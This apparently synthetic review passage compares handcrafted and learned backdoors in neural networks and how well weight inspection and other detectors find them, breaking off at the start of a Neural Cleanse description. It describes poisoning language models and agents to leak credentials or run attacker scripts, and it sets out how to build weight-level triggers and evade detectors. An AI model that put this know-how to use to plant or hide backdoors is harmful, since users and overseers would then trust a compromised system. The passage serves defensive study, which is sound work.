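# Detectability of handcrafted and learned backdoors in neural networks

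## Backdoors and the ways of inserting them

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that the network shows only when its input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network works normally, so a test on ordinary data will not reveal the backdoor. An image classifier might read road signs correctly but mistake a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it for a speed-limit sign. A language model might answer questions as usual but produce gibberish, or run an attacker's command, after a certain phrase.

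Attackers insert backdoors in two main ways. They can slip poisoned examples into the training data, so that ordinary training produces a learned backdoor, or they can directly change the parameters (weights and biases) of a trained network to make a handcrafted backdoor. A rarer kind, the architectural backdoor, lies in the network's structure of operations rather than in its parameter values. Learned and handcrafted backdoors can respond to the same trigger with the same output but leave different traces inside the network. This difference matters to anyone using someone else's network, because researchers developed most detection methods with learned backdoors in mind.

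### Basic terms

For images, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, write the insertion of a trigger as

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

Here x is the original image, Δ is the trigger pattern, and m is a mask that equals 1 at the pixels the pattern replaces and 0 everywhere else. A 4 × 4 trigger in a 28 × 28 image replaces 16 of the 784 pixels. The network f has a backdoor if f(x′) = t for practically any image x, where t is the target class, the output the attacker wants.

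Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the network classifies correctly, or Pr[f(x) = y] for inputs x with true labels y. Attack success rate is the share of inputs x′ carrying the trigger for which the network gives the attacker's chosen output t, or Pr[f(x′) = t]. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines both this way. The attacker needs both to be high, since a visible loss of clean accuracy would give the user a reason to reject the network.

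A high attack success rate is weak evidence of a backdoor by itself, because a broken classifier that outputs "0" for every input scores 100% if 0 is the target class. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, therefore also report how often the network assigns ordinary inputs from other classes to the target class. They also exclude test inputs that belong to the target class, because otherwise a ten-class network that ignores the trigger would still score about 10%.

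### The learned route

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack. In its scenario, a customer outsources the training of a network to a cloud provider and checks the returned parameters only by measuring accuracy on held-out images. A dishonest provider would ideally attach a second small network that detects the trigger and overrides the answer, but the customer has fixed the architecture, so the provider must get the same effect from the parameters alone. Gu and colleagues did this by adding the trigger to copies of training images, changing their labels, and training the network on a mixture of these poisoned examples and the original images.

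Their simplest case was MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They tried the single-pixel trigger on all 90 pairs of a true digit and a different target digit. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered images received a label other than the one the attacker chose.

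Training builds such a thing because of how gradient descent, the standard training method, updates the parameters. It measures a loss, a number that is high when outputs disagree with labels, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the loss is the usual cross-entropy, −log of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. The network computes these probabilities from one score per class, called the logit. Let h be the activation of an internal unit that a weight connects to the target class's logit, p the probability that the network currently gives the target class, and η the step size.

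- On a poisoned example, the label is the target class, and the weight rises by η(1 − p)h.
- On a clean example of another class, the same weight falls by ηph.

If a unit is active on images with and without the trigger, training pushes its weight to the target class both up and down. If it is active only when the trigger is present, training only pushes that weight up. For the same reason, earlier layers change to make such a unit respond more strongly. Any internal feature that links the trigger to the target lowers the loss, and gradient descent builds one from the attacker's examples without the attacker choosing which.

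In the digit classifiers, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters, small grids of weights that slide over the image, which appeared to do nothing but recognise the trigger. They then poisoned a larger network that finds US traffic signs in photographs, and it mistook more than 90% of the stop signs carrying the trigger for speed-limit signs. They saw no dedicated filters in this network, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer were active if and only if the trigger was present. They suspect that the trigger detector is built up over several layers because signs, and the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles. When they made these observations, they already knew the trigger and could compare images with and without it, two advantages that a defender doesn't have at the start.

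### How few poisoned examples suffice

The digit attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training data, and for some years researchers continued to state the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a percentage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that attacks on language models instead need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents. This makes large models easier to poison than a percentage would suggest, since even 0.1% of their training text is an enormous amount of writing. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added to their training text 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase.

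One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to implant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished network. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples.

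The step formula above fits this result. A unit that responds only to the trigger has zero activation on clean text, so its connection to the target does not change, however much clean text the model trains on. The formula does not fully explain the result, because long clean training afterwards slowly weakened some of the backdoors. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data.

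The number stays roughly put as the dataset grows, but it differs a good deal from one behaviour to another:

- Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, attacked a safety classifier, a model that flags dangerous queries to a chatbot, so that a secret phrase would let any query through.
- *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger.
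- Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, trained an agent, a language model that issues commands on a computer, to send out its user's credentials once the system date reached 2026.
- Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, work from Anthropic and its fellows programme, planted text that makes a later agent download and run an attacker's script.

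| Study | Stage poisoned | Poisoned examples and result |
|---|---|---|
| Bowers and colleagues | Fine-tuning | About 32 enough; 256 when the data also held near-misses of the phrase |
| *MetaBackdoor* | Fine-tuning | 90 gave about 91% success |
| Souly and colleagues | Initial training | 250 enough, 100 too few |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Fewer than 750 always failed; success common from about 1,000 |
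| Hu and colleagues | Initial training, then clean further training | 2,500 gave 1.4% success |

The 1.4% in the last row comes from only one training run, in which the trigger was a rare string of symbols. Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command. At their full dose, 0.1% of the training text or roughly half a million documents, the rare string worked on 10.5% of prompts, compared with 92.7% for an ordinary-looking file path. Their backdoor also had to survive a complete round of clean training that turned the model into an agent, a test that Souly and colleagues did not run.

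Near the threshold, a backdoor's success depends partly on chance. Among 161 training runs by Pallakonda and colleagues, four differed only in their random seed. These four ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Success also depends on the model. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that poisoning for misclassification succeeded almost completely in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters but in only 2–15% of cases in Llama-3.1-8B, which was the model most vulnerable to a different backdoor.

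Clean examples help the attacker in one way, by keeping the behaviour tied to its trigger. In 31 of the 36 successful runs where poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, the model misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary prompts. The same was true of only 7 of the 27 where poisoned examples were in the majority.

### The handcrafted route

A backdoor is a property of the finished function f, which depends only on the architecture and the parameters. The definition therefore does not depend on how the parameters were set. Gu and colleagues already allowed for a provider who sets them by hand, though they built their own backdoors by poisoning the training data.

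One neuron is enough to show the principle. A common type of neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, the bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let x1 and x2 be two pixels, each 0 (dark) or 1 (bright), and let the trigger be "x1 dark, x2 bright". Give x1 the weight −1, x2 the weight +1, and set the bias to −0.5:

h = max(0, x2 − x1 − 0.5)

| x1 | x2 | x2 − x1 − 0.5 | h |
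|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The neuron fires only for the trigger. The attacker connects it to the target class's logit with a weight of 20, so the trigger raises that logit by 10, which is usually enough to make the network predict the target class. In the other three cases the neuron contributes zero and the network's output is unchanged. The attacker only has to set four numbers, without showing the network a poisoned example or computing a loss. Clean accuracy drops only if ordinary images happen to have a dark x1 and a bright x2, so an attacker prefers a pattern that natural images rarely contain.

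Hong and colleagues build the same condition, "not x1 and x2", out of separate neurons for "not" and "and". With "or" as a third building block, an attacker can in principle write any logical condition into the weights.

A trained network has no neurons set aside for a backdoor, so the attacker has to find some that can be changed with little loss of accuracy. Hong and colleagues switch off one unit at a time and check whether accuracy on a small sample suffers. In a convolutional network, they could alter about 90% of the filters individually with less than a 5% loss of accuracy. From the units that can be changed, they pick those whose activation already differs somewhat between clean and triggered images, and then strengthen the incoming weights until the two ranges of activation hardly overlap. In convolutional layers they can also write the trigger pattern into a filter, so that the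 filter responds strongly wherever the pattern occurs. Finally, they increase the weights between the chosen units and the target class's logit. The resulting path has the same two parts as the toy example, a detector for the trigger and a strong connection to the target.

Recent work has made such edits much easier to produce. According to *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), Takehi and colleagues introduced weight-space programming as a way to improve models. In this method, a general-purpose language model reads another network's weights and rewrites them on instruction. Wang and colleagues asked five language models to write backdoors this way, without task data, gradients or the ability to run the network they were editing. All five succeeded on a small digit classifier, in one case by changing six parameters. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also succeeded on a larger image classifier and on a language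 model with half a billion parameters. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) describes a similar setting in which the editing model may also look at activations and a few labelled examples, but has no training tools or recipe.

Wang and colleagues also measured how many parameters each approach changes. One successful edit of the language model changed 0.02% of its parameters. Fine-tuning on poisoned data reached the same 100% attack success rate but changed between 96% and 99.8% of them. Fine-tuning on clean data also changed 69% of the parameters with one method and practically all of them with another, so a widespread change is not by itself a sign of a backdoor.

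### The design of the Hong study

Hong and colleagues made the most detailed side-by-side comparison of handcrafted and learned backdoors, putting both kinds into networks for the same tasks. They used four image datasets: MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 (small pictures of ten kinds of object) and PubFigs (faces of public figures). They tested a fully connected network, plain convolutional networks, and two deeper convolutional designs, ResNet18 and Inception-ResNetV1. The triggers were a plain square, a checkerboard, a random pattern and a watermark. For the small images, the square patterns measured 4 × 4 pixels and sat in the lower right corner.

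The learned backdoors were inserted by poisoning 5–20% of the training data. Handcrafting started from a cleanly trained network and used 50 to 250 sample images to find which units responded to what. Editing took a few minutes on a laptop for most networks. Every reported handcrafted backdoor had an attack success rate of at least 96% and lowered clean accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points. The learned backdoors did about equally well on both measures.

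Hong and colleagues give no figures for cases where a trigger did not suit the task or where both routes failed, so the 96% describes only combinations that worked. They report results for only one trigger on each of the two deeper networks. For those networks and the CIFAR-10 convolutional network, the attackers edited the weights and also used gradients to adjust the trigger pattern until the network's inner layers responded to it strongly. Handcrafting in these cases means only that the attackers did not use gradients to change the weights after clean training. The attackers also knew the common defences and shaped their edits with them in mind, while the poisoned baselines were ordinary ones. A difference in how well a defence works on handcrafted and poisoned backdoors may therefore reflect the attackers' extra effort as much as the absence of training.

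### Between the two routes

Many attacks combine the two routes. In a gradient-guided edit, the attacker directly changes a trained network's parameters, often only a few of them, but uses gradients to choose the change. Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, spread very small changes over the weights of a trained network. They searched within a fixed distance of the original parameters θ for a perturbation δ such that the network with parameters θ + δ kept its old predictions and also responded to the trigger. *Dormant Neural Trojans* (2022) treats such perturbations as a replacement for data poisoning. Other gradient-guided edits change a handful of parameters by a large amount. *TrojanMaxxing* describes BadEdit, a method for language models, as using a small set of poisoned samples to determine an edit to the weights. It is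 hard to draw conclusions from any of these attacks about whether training makes backdoors detectable, because they skip the long training run but still optimise towards the trigger.

The same ambiguity affects the best-known recent case, Microsoft's *Lazare, veni foras* (2026). Zeng, Severi and colleagues rewrote fewer than ten dormant neurons in the last feed-forward block of language models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. A neuron is dormant if removing it barely changes the model's predictions. Each edited neuron contributes one piece of the attacker's command. The researchers can compute the new weights directly from the model's activations, which is handcrafting in the strict sense. They can also refine those weights with a few hundred gradient steps that leave all other parameters unchanged, and the main results come from this refined version. It produced the command in at least 98.8%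 of triggered test cases in an 8-billion-parameter model. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the rate was 51%, or 84% with about a hundred times as many samples.

Attackers who run the training themselves also insert learned backdoors, but they can do more than add examples. Gu and colleagues let the dishonest provider change the training settings too, and other attackers rewrite the loss function. A publisher who fine-tunes and releases a model, as in Pallakonda and colleagues' scenario, has all of these options.

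Such an attacker can also modify a learned backdoor by hand. When Gu and colleagues retrained their poisoned US traffic-sign network to read Swedish signs, the trigger still cut accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. To strengthen the backdoor, they returned to the US network, where gradient descent had produced neurons that fired only for the trigger, and multiplied those neurons' input weights. With a factor of 20, the retrained network's accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs, but also to 68.3% on clean ones.

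### What a defender may hold

A defender is anyone who wants to detect or remove a backdoor in a network. Their options depend first on their access to the network, and then on what other resources they have. White-box access means full access to the network's parameters, while black-box access allows only queries.

The best-equipped defender has the training data and can screen it for suspicious examples before or after training. Such defences often pass the examples through a network and look within each class for a cluster whose internal activations differ from the rest.

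A defender without the training data may still have some clean data for the same task. The defender can fine-tune the network on this data in the hope of removing a backdoor, or use fine-pruning, which removes units that are inactive on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the remaining network. The defender can also use clean inputs for trigger reconstruction, a search for the unknown input pattern that activates a suspected backdoor.

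Some defenders have a reference model, a trusted copy of the original network, and can compare the suspect copy with it weight by weight. The figures from Wang and colleagues suggest how much this could help against a small edit, if nobody has since fine-tuned the suspect copy. A reference can be hard to get. In one audit that Pallakonda and colleagues tested, the defender has to train a benign model with the same recipe as the suspect, which a company that hosts models might manage but an ordinary user could not.

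In the last and most common case, the defender has only the suspect network. The defender can then study the statistics of its weights or apply a classifier trained on other networks, some with backdoors and some without. A user can also monitor a deployed agent's actions and block dangerous commands, which requires no access to the model. This may stop the harm without identifying its source.

A useful single number for comparing detectors is the distinguishing advantage, the absolute difference between a detector's true positive rate and its false positive rate. A detector that flags 90% of networks with backdoors and 10% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.8. Guessing gives 0 and perfect detection gives 1. The advantage means little without a statement of what information and resources the detector had.

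Defences that screen training data cannot detect a handcrafted backdoor, because the attacker inserts it after the network has been trained on clean data. Hong and colleagues point out that defences that limit the influence of poisoned examples during training fail for the same reason. This makes no difference to somebody who downloads a network without its training data, because they could not have screened the data for a learned backdoor either. It matters to developers who train their own models, but an attacker needs write access to the finished weights to handcraft a backdoor in those models. The attacker therefore has to be an insider or an intruder, whereas a poisoner may only have to publish text where the developer's web crawler will collect it.

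## What weight inspection shows

A defender with white-box access can look for a backdoor in a network's parameters, often without running the network. If the defender also has an earlier version of the network as a reference model, they can subtract its weights from the current ones and study the difference. Otherwise, they can only check whether some weights look unusual compared with the rest of the network or with other networks of the same design.

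Whether handcrafted or learned backdoors are harder to find may depend on whether the inspector has a reference to compare the weights against. Without a reference, experiments so far do not show that handcrafted backdoors are harder to find than learned ones, though they cover only a few ways of handcrafting. With the right reference, a small handcrafted edit is much easier to find than a backdoor learned during fine-tuning.

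### Plots of whole layers

The simplest inspection plots a histogram of all the weights in a layer. In a trained network, the histogram is usually a bell curve around zero. If an attacker had inserted a few enormous weights, they would appear as isolated points far out on either side.

In Appendix E of their study, Hong and colleagues plotted the parameter distributions of three versions of a small fully connected network that recognizes house numbers: a clean one, one with a learned backdoor and one with a handcrafted backdoor. They chose this network because handcrafting had changed a larger share of its parameters than in any of their other networks. In all three versions, the parameters closely followed a normal distribution. Hong and colleagues conclude that even a defender who knows a clean model would struggle to tell the versions apart.

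These plots are weak evidence that handcrafted backdoors are invisible. They cover only one network, no trained detector was applied to them, and the attackers deliberately kept their edits within each layer's existing range of weights. The poisoned network's weights also looked normal, yet other tests find most poisoned networks from their weights alone, so a normal bell curve doesn't rule out a detectable backdoor. Part of the reason is that the plots pool the weights for all classes. In a network with ten classes, only a tenth of the last layer's weights lead to the target class, and a modest shift in that tenth doesn't show when plotted with the rest.

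### The row of the target class

Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, looked at that tenth separately. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each class. The logit of class i is

w_i · h + b_i

where h lists the activations of the layer before, w_i is the row of weights for class i, and b_i is its bias.

In an ordinary network, the weights of a row rise only on images of its own class, as the step formula in the previous section implies. But a poisoned picture of a cat, with a small trigger in the corner, still has most of the features of a cat while being labelled as the target class, so training adds cat features to the target's row. The same happens with dogs, ships and every other class. In most networks the activations in h are never negative, so all these additions raise the row's average weight. According to the *Trojans in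 Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the target class in the finished network has to accept a much wider range of features than the other classes do.

To find such a row, Fields and colleagues average the weights of each row and calculate

Q = (largest average − second largest) / (largest average − smallest)

Suppose the averages run from −0.006 to 0.010, and the second largest is 0.002. Then Q is 0.008 / 0.016, or 0.5. For a network with eight classes, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier with 90% confidence. The calculation needs no images and takes a fraction of a second.

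The test was developed on learned backdoors. The main collection came from the TrojAI project and contained 174 networks with backdoors and 502 clean ones, in many architectures. For triggers in the form of small coloured polygons, the test missed 2% of the backdoors and flagged 3.8% of the clean networks at a threshold of 0.38. That is a distinguishing advantage of 0.94, which is slightly overstated because the threshold was chosen after seeing the scores. Backdoors triggered by photo filters applied to the whole image were harder to detect, and the study reports two different miss rates for them at a false positive rate of 9%. The rate is 2% in the text, which gives an advantage of 0.89, and 16.3% in the table, which gives 0.75.

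Fields and colleagues found that the target class's row stood out whether they attacked the rarest or the most common of the German traffic sign classes they compared, which had 210 and 2,250 training images respectively. They tested both because poisoning also enlarges the target class, and the extra examples alone might raise its row.

The test failed on one network that estimates people's ages. Its backdoor came from TrojanNN, an attack that builds a trigger around neurons of a trained network and then retrains only part of it. The attack raised the average of the target's row, but that average had started so low that the row still didn't stand out. Fields and colleagues could see the rise only because they had a benign version of the network to compare it with.

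The strength of the trace also depends on how the attacker trains:

- **Amount of poison.** In the TrojAI networks, Q tended to be higher when a larger share of the training data was poisoned. The correlation was 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters.
- **Training against the test.** When Fields and colleagues trained networks to keep the target's average in line with the others, the outlier vanished. Clean accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.8%, however, and many weights in the target's row now had almost the same small negative value, which was easy to see by eye.

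### What the row test implies for an edit

Fields and colleagues did not try their test on handcrafted backdoors, and their derivation does not cover them, since a direct edit involves no long series of training steps. But every backdoor has to win at the logits, however it came about. Let s be the change that the trigger causes in the activations h. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, write the requirement for a target class t and every other class j in this form:

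(w_t − w_j) · h + (w_t − w_j) · s + (b_t − b_j) > c

Here c is a positive margin. The first part is the network's result without the trigger. It is normally negative for a picture of class j, so the other two parts have to outweigh it.

An attacker or a training run can satisfy this inequality in several ways. The target's row can have unusually large weights, its bias can be unusually high, or the earlier layers can produce such a large s that ordinary weights in the last layer are enough. Only the first raises the row's average, and not always by much. The toy backdoor in the previous section used one weight of 20. In a last layer with 512 inputs, adding 20 to one weight raises the row's average by about 0.04, which may not exceed the normal differences between rows. The row test should therefore catch some handcrafted backdoors and miss others.

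Weight inspection should also miss some learned backdoors, and Yu and colleagues found examples. In one ResNet18 with a learned backdoor, training had raised the bias of the target's row but left its weights much like those of the other rows. In other networks, only the upper quarter of the row's weights had shifted, or the row had developed a long tail of negative weights.

### Detectors that learn from other networks

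If no single statistic works everywhere, a defender can train a classifier to learn from examples which ones to use. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2021), Xu, Wang and colleagues trained such a meta-classifier on a collection of clean and backdoored networks, then used it to classify new ones. Because a meta-classifier learns from the backdoors in its collection, it may miss kinds that look different. Yu and colleagues make this criticism of trained detectors in general, and add that researchers have evaluated many of them only on fixed combinations of dataset, architecture and attack. Neither they nor Hong and colleagues report testing a meta-classifier on a handcrafted backdoor.

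Yu and colleagues propose a detector, DFBScanner, that computes up to 62 statistics for each class from the last layer alone. These include the average weight, the variance, the length of the class's weight vector, the bias, and how much the vector's direction differs from those of the other classes. Yu and colleagues trained 160 clean networks and 864 with backdoors to choose the most useful statistics for each architecture and to set the thresholds. DFBScanner flags a network if its scores across the classes differ too much from the average pattern in clean networks.

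On 1,200 networks with backdoors and 210 clean ones, DFBScanner had a true positive rate of 97.17% and a false positive rate of 0.95%, an advantage of 0.96. On the same networks, the row test of Fields and colleagues had rates of 64.08% and 11.43%, an advantage of 0.53. On a larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean networks, DFBScanner's false positive rate rose to 4.19%, but its advantage was still 0.93.

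*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes HTell, a related detector that also examines the last layers of the network. HTell feeds random noise directly into these layers and records which classes come out. A clean network's outputs are spread fairly evenly across the classes, while a backdoored network tends to output the target class more often, because that class takes up too much of the space of possible activations. In the main benchmark, HTell detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones.

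Both detectors need other networks of the same architecture to set their thresholds. This requirement is harder to meet for someone who has downloaded one unusual network than for a platform that hosts thousands. Yu and colleagues also simulated a platform with no labelled examples, where DFBScanner could only compare the uploaded networks with one another. Each group of clean networks had three backdoored ones hidden in it, and DFBScanner found 51 of the 54 backdoored networks with no false alarms.

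### How direct edits score

Almost all the backdoors in the benchmark totals above are learned. The best evidence on handcrafted ones comes from DFBA, a method that needs neither training nor data. It picks one neuron in every layer except the last and changes their parameters so that they form a path that responds to the trigger. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao and Jia, 2024) reports that DFBA had a 100% attack success rate and got past six of the best defences of the time.

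Yu and colleagues put DFBA backdoors into 64 networks and applied the row test and DFBScanner. They also tested bit-flip attacks, which search for a few bits of the stored weights to change and so count as gradient-guided edits. The table also includes some of their results for learned backdoors with patch triggers. It combines results for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, except for the bit flips, which they tested only on CIFAR-10.

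| Backdoor | Network | Found by row test | Found by DFBScanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | GoogleNet | 72 of 72 | 72 of 72 |
| Learned | ResNet18 | 71 of 72 | 72 of 72 |
| Learned | PreactResNet18 | 0 of 72 | 68 of 72 |
| Learned | CNN6 (small) | 35 of 72 | 48 of 72 |
| Handcrafted (DFBA) | ResNet18 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Handcrafted (DFBA) | VGG16 | 1 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Gradient-guided (bit flips) | ResNet18 | 13 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
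| Gradient-guided (bit flips) | VGG16 | 11 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The row test's results depended more on the network's architecture than on how the backdoor was inserted. The test caught every DFBA backdoor in ResNet18 and almost none in VGG16. It also caught every learned patch backdoor in GoogleNet and none in PreactResNet18. It missed most learned patch backdoors in VGG16 as well, detecting only 3% of those in CIFAR-10 networks and 45% of those in traffic-sign networks in the HTell study. VGG16 and CNN6 both end in several fully connected layers, and the DFBScanner study suggests that the anomaly is diluted across them.

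DFBScanner found all the edits in these tests, with no false positives. From Yu and colleagues' description, its configuration set appears to have consisted of trained networks, so the traces of learned backdoors seem to have helped it detect handcrafted ones. Abbasi and colleagues warn in their survey that many classical tools for cleaning data and reconstructing triggers struggle with backdoors placed directly in the parameters, but DFBScanner did not struggle with this attack.

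The result for DFBA, a single construction, does not establish that handcrafted backdoors in general are easy to see. DFBA's path is only one neuron wide, and that neuron has to deliver a strong signal to the last layer by itself, which may explain the clear mark it leaves there. Hong and colleagues spread their path over several neurons in each layer and monitored the size of the weights, but Yu and colleagues did not test those networks. DFBA's designers also could not have prepared for the detector, which appeared two years later.

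Learned backdoors also get past these detectors when the attacker prepares for them. Yu and colleagues trained networks under a penalty that kept the rows and biases of all classes similar, and DFBScanner's true positive rate dropped to 65% on CIFAR-10 and 56.7% on traffic signs. DFBScanner reads only the last layer, and when the backdoor lay entirely outside that layer, the rates were 11.7% and 2.5%. However, the attack success rates of those backdoors were 8 to 9 percentage points lower.

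Even without such preparation, learned backdoors vary widely in how easily weight inspection detects them. In the HTell study, the row test detected 43 of 48 learned backdoors in ResNets when 10% of the training images were poisoned, but only 32 of 48 at 1%. It detected 43 of 44 backdoors from an attack called Adaptive-patch, but only 6 of 44 from LOTUS, which uses different triggers for different groups of images. HTell detected 87 of the 88 backdoors from these two attacks. Some backdoors give every class its own wrong answer instead of sending all triggered images to one target. A single row need not stand out in these cases, so a test for one outlier is poorly suited to them. DFBScanner, which compares the whole weight pattern with those of clean networks, detected all 120 such backdoors.

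### Channels that react too strongly

The last layer is only one place to look. A backdoor also needs units that notice the trigger, and these may have conspicuous weights of their own. Consider a unit that computes max(0, w · x + b). If the input changes from x to x′, its output can change by at most

‖w‖ × ‖x′ − x‖

where ‖ ‖ denotes the length of a vector. A small trigger changes the input only a little, so if it is to have a large effect, some units on the way must be able to turn small changes into big ones. For these units the bound is high, and a defender can calculate it from the weights alone.

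In 2022, Zheng and colleagues used this idea to build CLP, a method for removing backdoors from convolutional networks. CLP calculates a sensitivity bound for every channel (the output of one filter) and removes the channels whose bound is far above their layer's average. It does not determine whether the network had a backdoor. But if the attack stops working after CLP, the backdoor must have depended on channels with conspicuous weights.

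The reasoning behind CLP started from learned backdoors. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu and Koffas (2025) cite CLP to support the view that training a backdoor substantially increases the parameters of the neurons involved. They ask whether this still holds for newer poisoning attacks designed to make the trigger invisible, such as WaNet, which warps images too slightly for people to notice.

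Xu and Koffas added the trigger to clean images and measured the average change in activation for each of 512 channels in a late layer of ResNet18. In networks with backdoors, some channels reacted far more strongly than any in a clean network, even when the trigger was invisible. In one test, switching off the channels that reacted most strongly removed the backdoor for all ten attacks while keeping good accuracy on clean images. They suspect that invisible triggers may need more prominent channels than visible ones, because the network has to amplify such a small change to the image more.

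So an inconspicuous trigger can leave conspicuous units, but this measurement requires the trigger, which a defender does not have. CLP does not need the trigger. Xu and Koffas applied it to a CIFAR-10 network with each of 12 backdoors, 11 learned and one from DFBA. The attack success rate fell below 10% in nine cases, including DFBA, whose rate fell from 100% to 9.57% while clean accuracy stayed at 89%. WaNet dropped to 2.1%. *BadNets*, which uses a simple patch, kept a 49% success rate, and two other learned backdoors, Narcissus and Adap-blend, barely changed, at 97.8% and 99.6%. On this evidence, DFBA's direct edit was more exposed to weight inspection than some of the learned backdoors.

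CLP was much less effective on a larger network with 200 classes, where six of eight learned backdoors kept attack success rates above 60%. Xu and Koffas did not test DFBA on that network. They also designed a learned backdoor, Grond, to avoid prominent channels by spreading its effect over many channels. On CIFAR-10, its attack success rate was still about 87% after CLP. Ordinary backdoor training therefore tends to produce prominent channels, but an attacker who controls the training can avoid them.

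Xu and Koffas mention the handcrafted backdoors of Hong and colleagues but did not include them in their experiments. The result of testing them is hard to predict, because a filter's sensitivity bound depends on all its weights together and can be high even if each weight is within the normal range. Running CLP on those networks would take little compute and be more informative than the bell curves. The result would still not apply to every possible edit, because some edits provably cannot be found efficiently.

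### With a reference model

Weight inspection is a very different task when a reference model is available. The reason is clear from the exact parameter counts that Wang and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model they used to classify news articles. The two attacks they compared both started from the same cleanly fine-tuned copy and reached a 100% attack success rate.

| Change to the model | Parameters changed |
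|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning of the original | 494,032,259 |
| Poisoned fine-tuning of the clean copy | 493,250,673 |
| Direct edit of the clean copy | 119,300 |

The poisoned fine-tuning changed more than four thousand times as many parameters as the handcrafted edit, but clean fine-tuning does too, so the count does not reveal the backdoor. Comparing weights also cannot separate the learned backdoor from the ordinary changes mixed in with it. With the handcrafted edit, every parameter that differs from the clean copy is part of the backdoor, so a defender can examine those 119,300 values and ignore the remaining 494 million.

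Hong and colleagues based their remark about a defender who knows a clean model on a comparison of overall weight distributions. Their handcrafted networks began as clean ones, so subtracting each original weight from its counterpart in the backdoored network would give nonzero values only where the attackers had changed something.

The advantage depends on comparing the model with its last version before the attack. Suppose a supplier fine-tunes a public model, edits the result and delivers it, and the customer has only the public model to compare it with. The two models then differ in nearly all parameters, and only about one in 4,100 of these differences comes from the edit, so the comparison would help the customer little more than it would with a learned backdoor.

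Some edits change many parameters. The perturbations of Garg and colleagues, described in the previous section, are tiny but spread over the weights of the whole network. By the number of changed parameters, such an edit would resemble fine-tuning, even though it involves no ordinary training run. This resemblance would not matter to a defender who expected no change at all, because a single altered value would then be enough to raise suspicion, whether the backdoor was handcrafted or learned.

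A defender who has the exact clean original could just use it, so comparing weights against it is most useful for checking that a running copy is still the one its owner installed. Bit-flip attacks, for example, can alter the weights in a computer's memory while the network is in use. The owner should still have the original file and could compare it with the weights in memory to detect the change, without needing to know what backdoors look like.

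For learned backdoors, a benign reference model can help less directly, by showing where the weights moved. The row test missed the backdoor in the age-estimation network, but when Fields and colleagues compared the network with its benign version, they immediately saw that the average weight of the target class had risen while those of all the other classes had fallen. Whether such comparisons can distinguish poisoned language models from edited ones is a separate question, which researchers have studied using outlier scores.

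## What trigger reconstruction finds

Trigger reconstruction looks for a backdoor's effect on the model's outputs rather than inspecting the weights. The defender searches for a single input pattern that makes the model assign every image to the same class. The search follows gradients, so it requires white-box access. It usually also requires some clean images, but not the training data or a reference model.

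Every classifier will give all images the same label if a large enough pattern is pasted over them. For example, a network will label every image "cat" if a picture of a cat covers the whole image. The sign of a backdoor is a pattern that has this effect even though it is far too small to hide the rest of the image.

In some but not all experiments, triggers were harder to reconstruct from handcrafted backdoors than from learned ones. The differences were clearest in small networks and with DFBA, the one-neuron-wide path described above, whose design cuts off the gradient that most searches follow. Another result, from testing the standard search method on handcrafted backdoors, probably reflects the trigger's size rather than the handcrafting.

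### Neural Cleanse step by step

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), the standard method, starts from a bound on trigger size. If a 16-pixel trigger makes the network classify every image as class t, then the smallest pattern with that effect has at most 16 pixels. For a class without a backdoor, the smallest pattern should be much larger, because it has to override what the image shows.

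The method has three steps:

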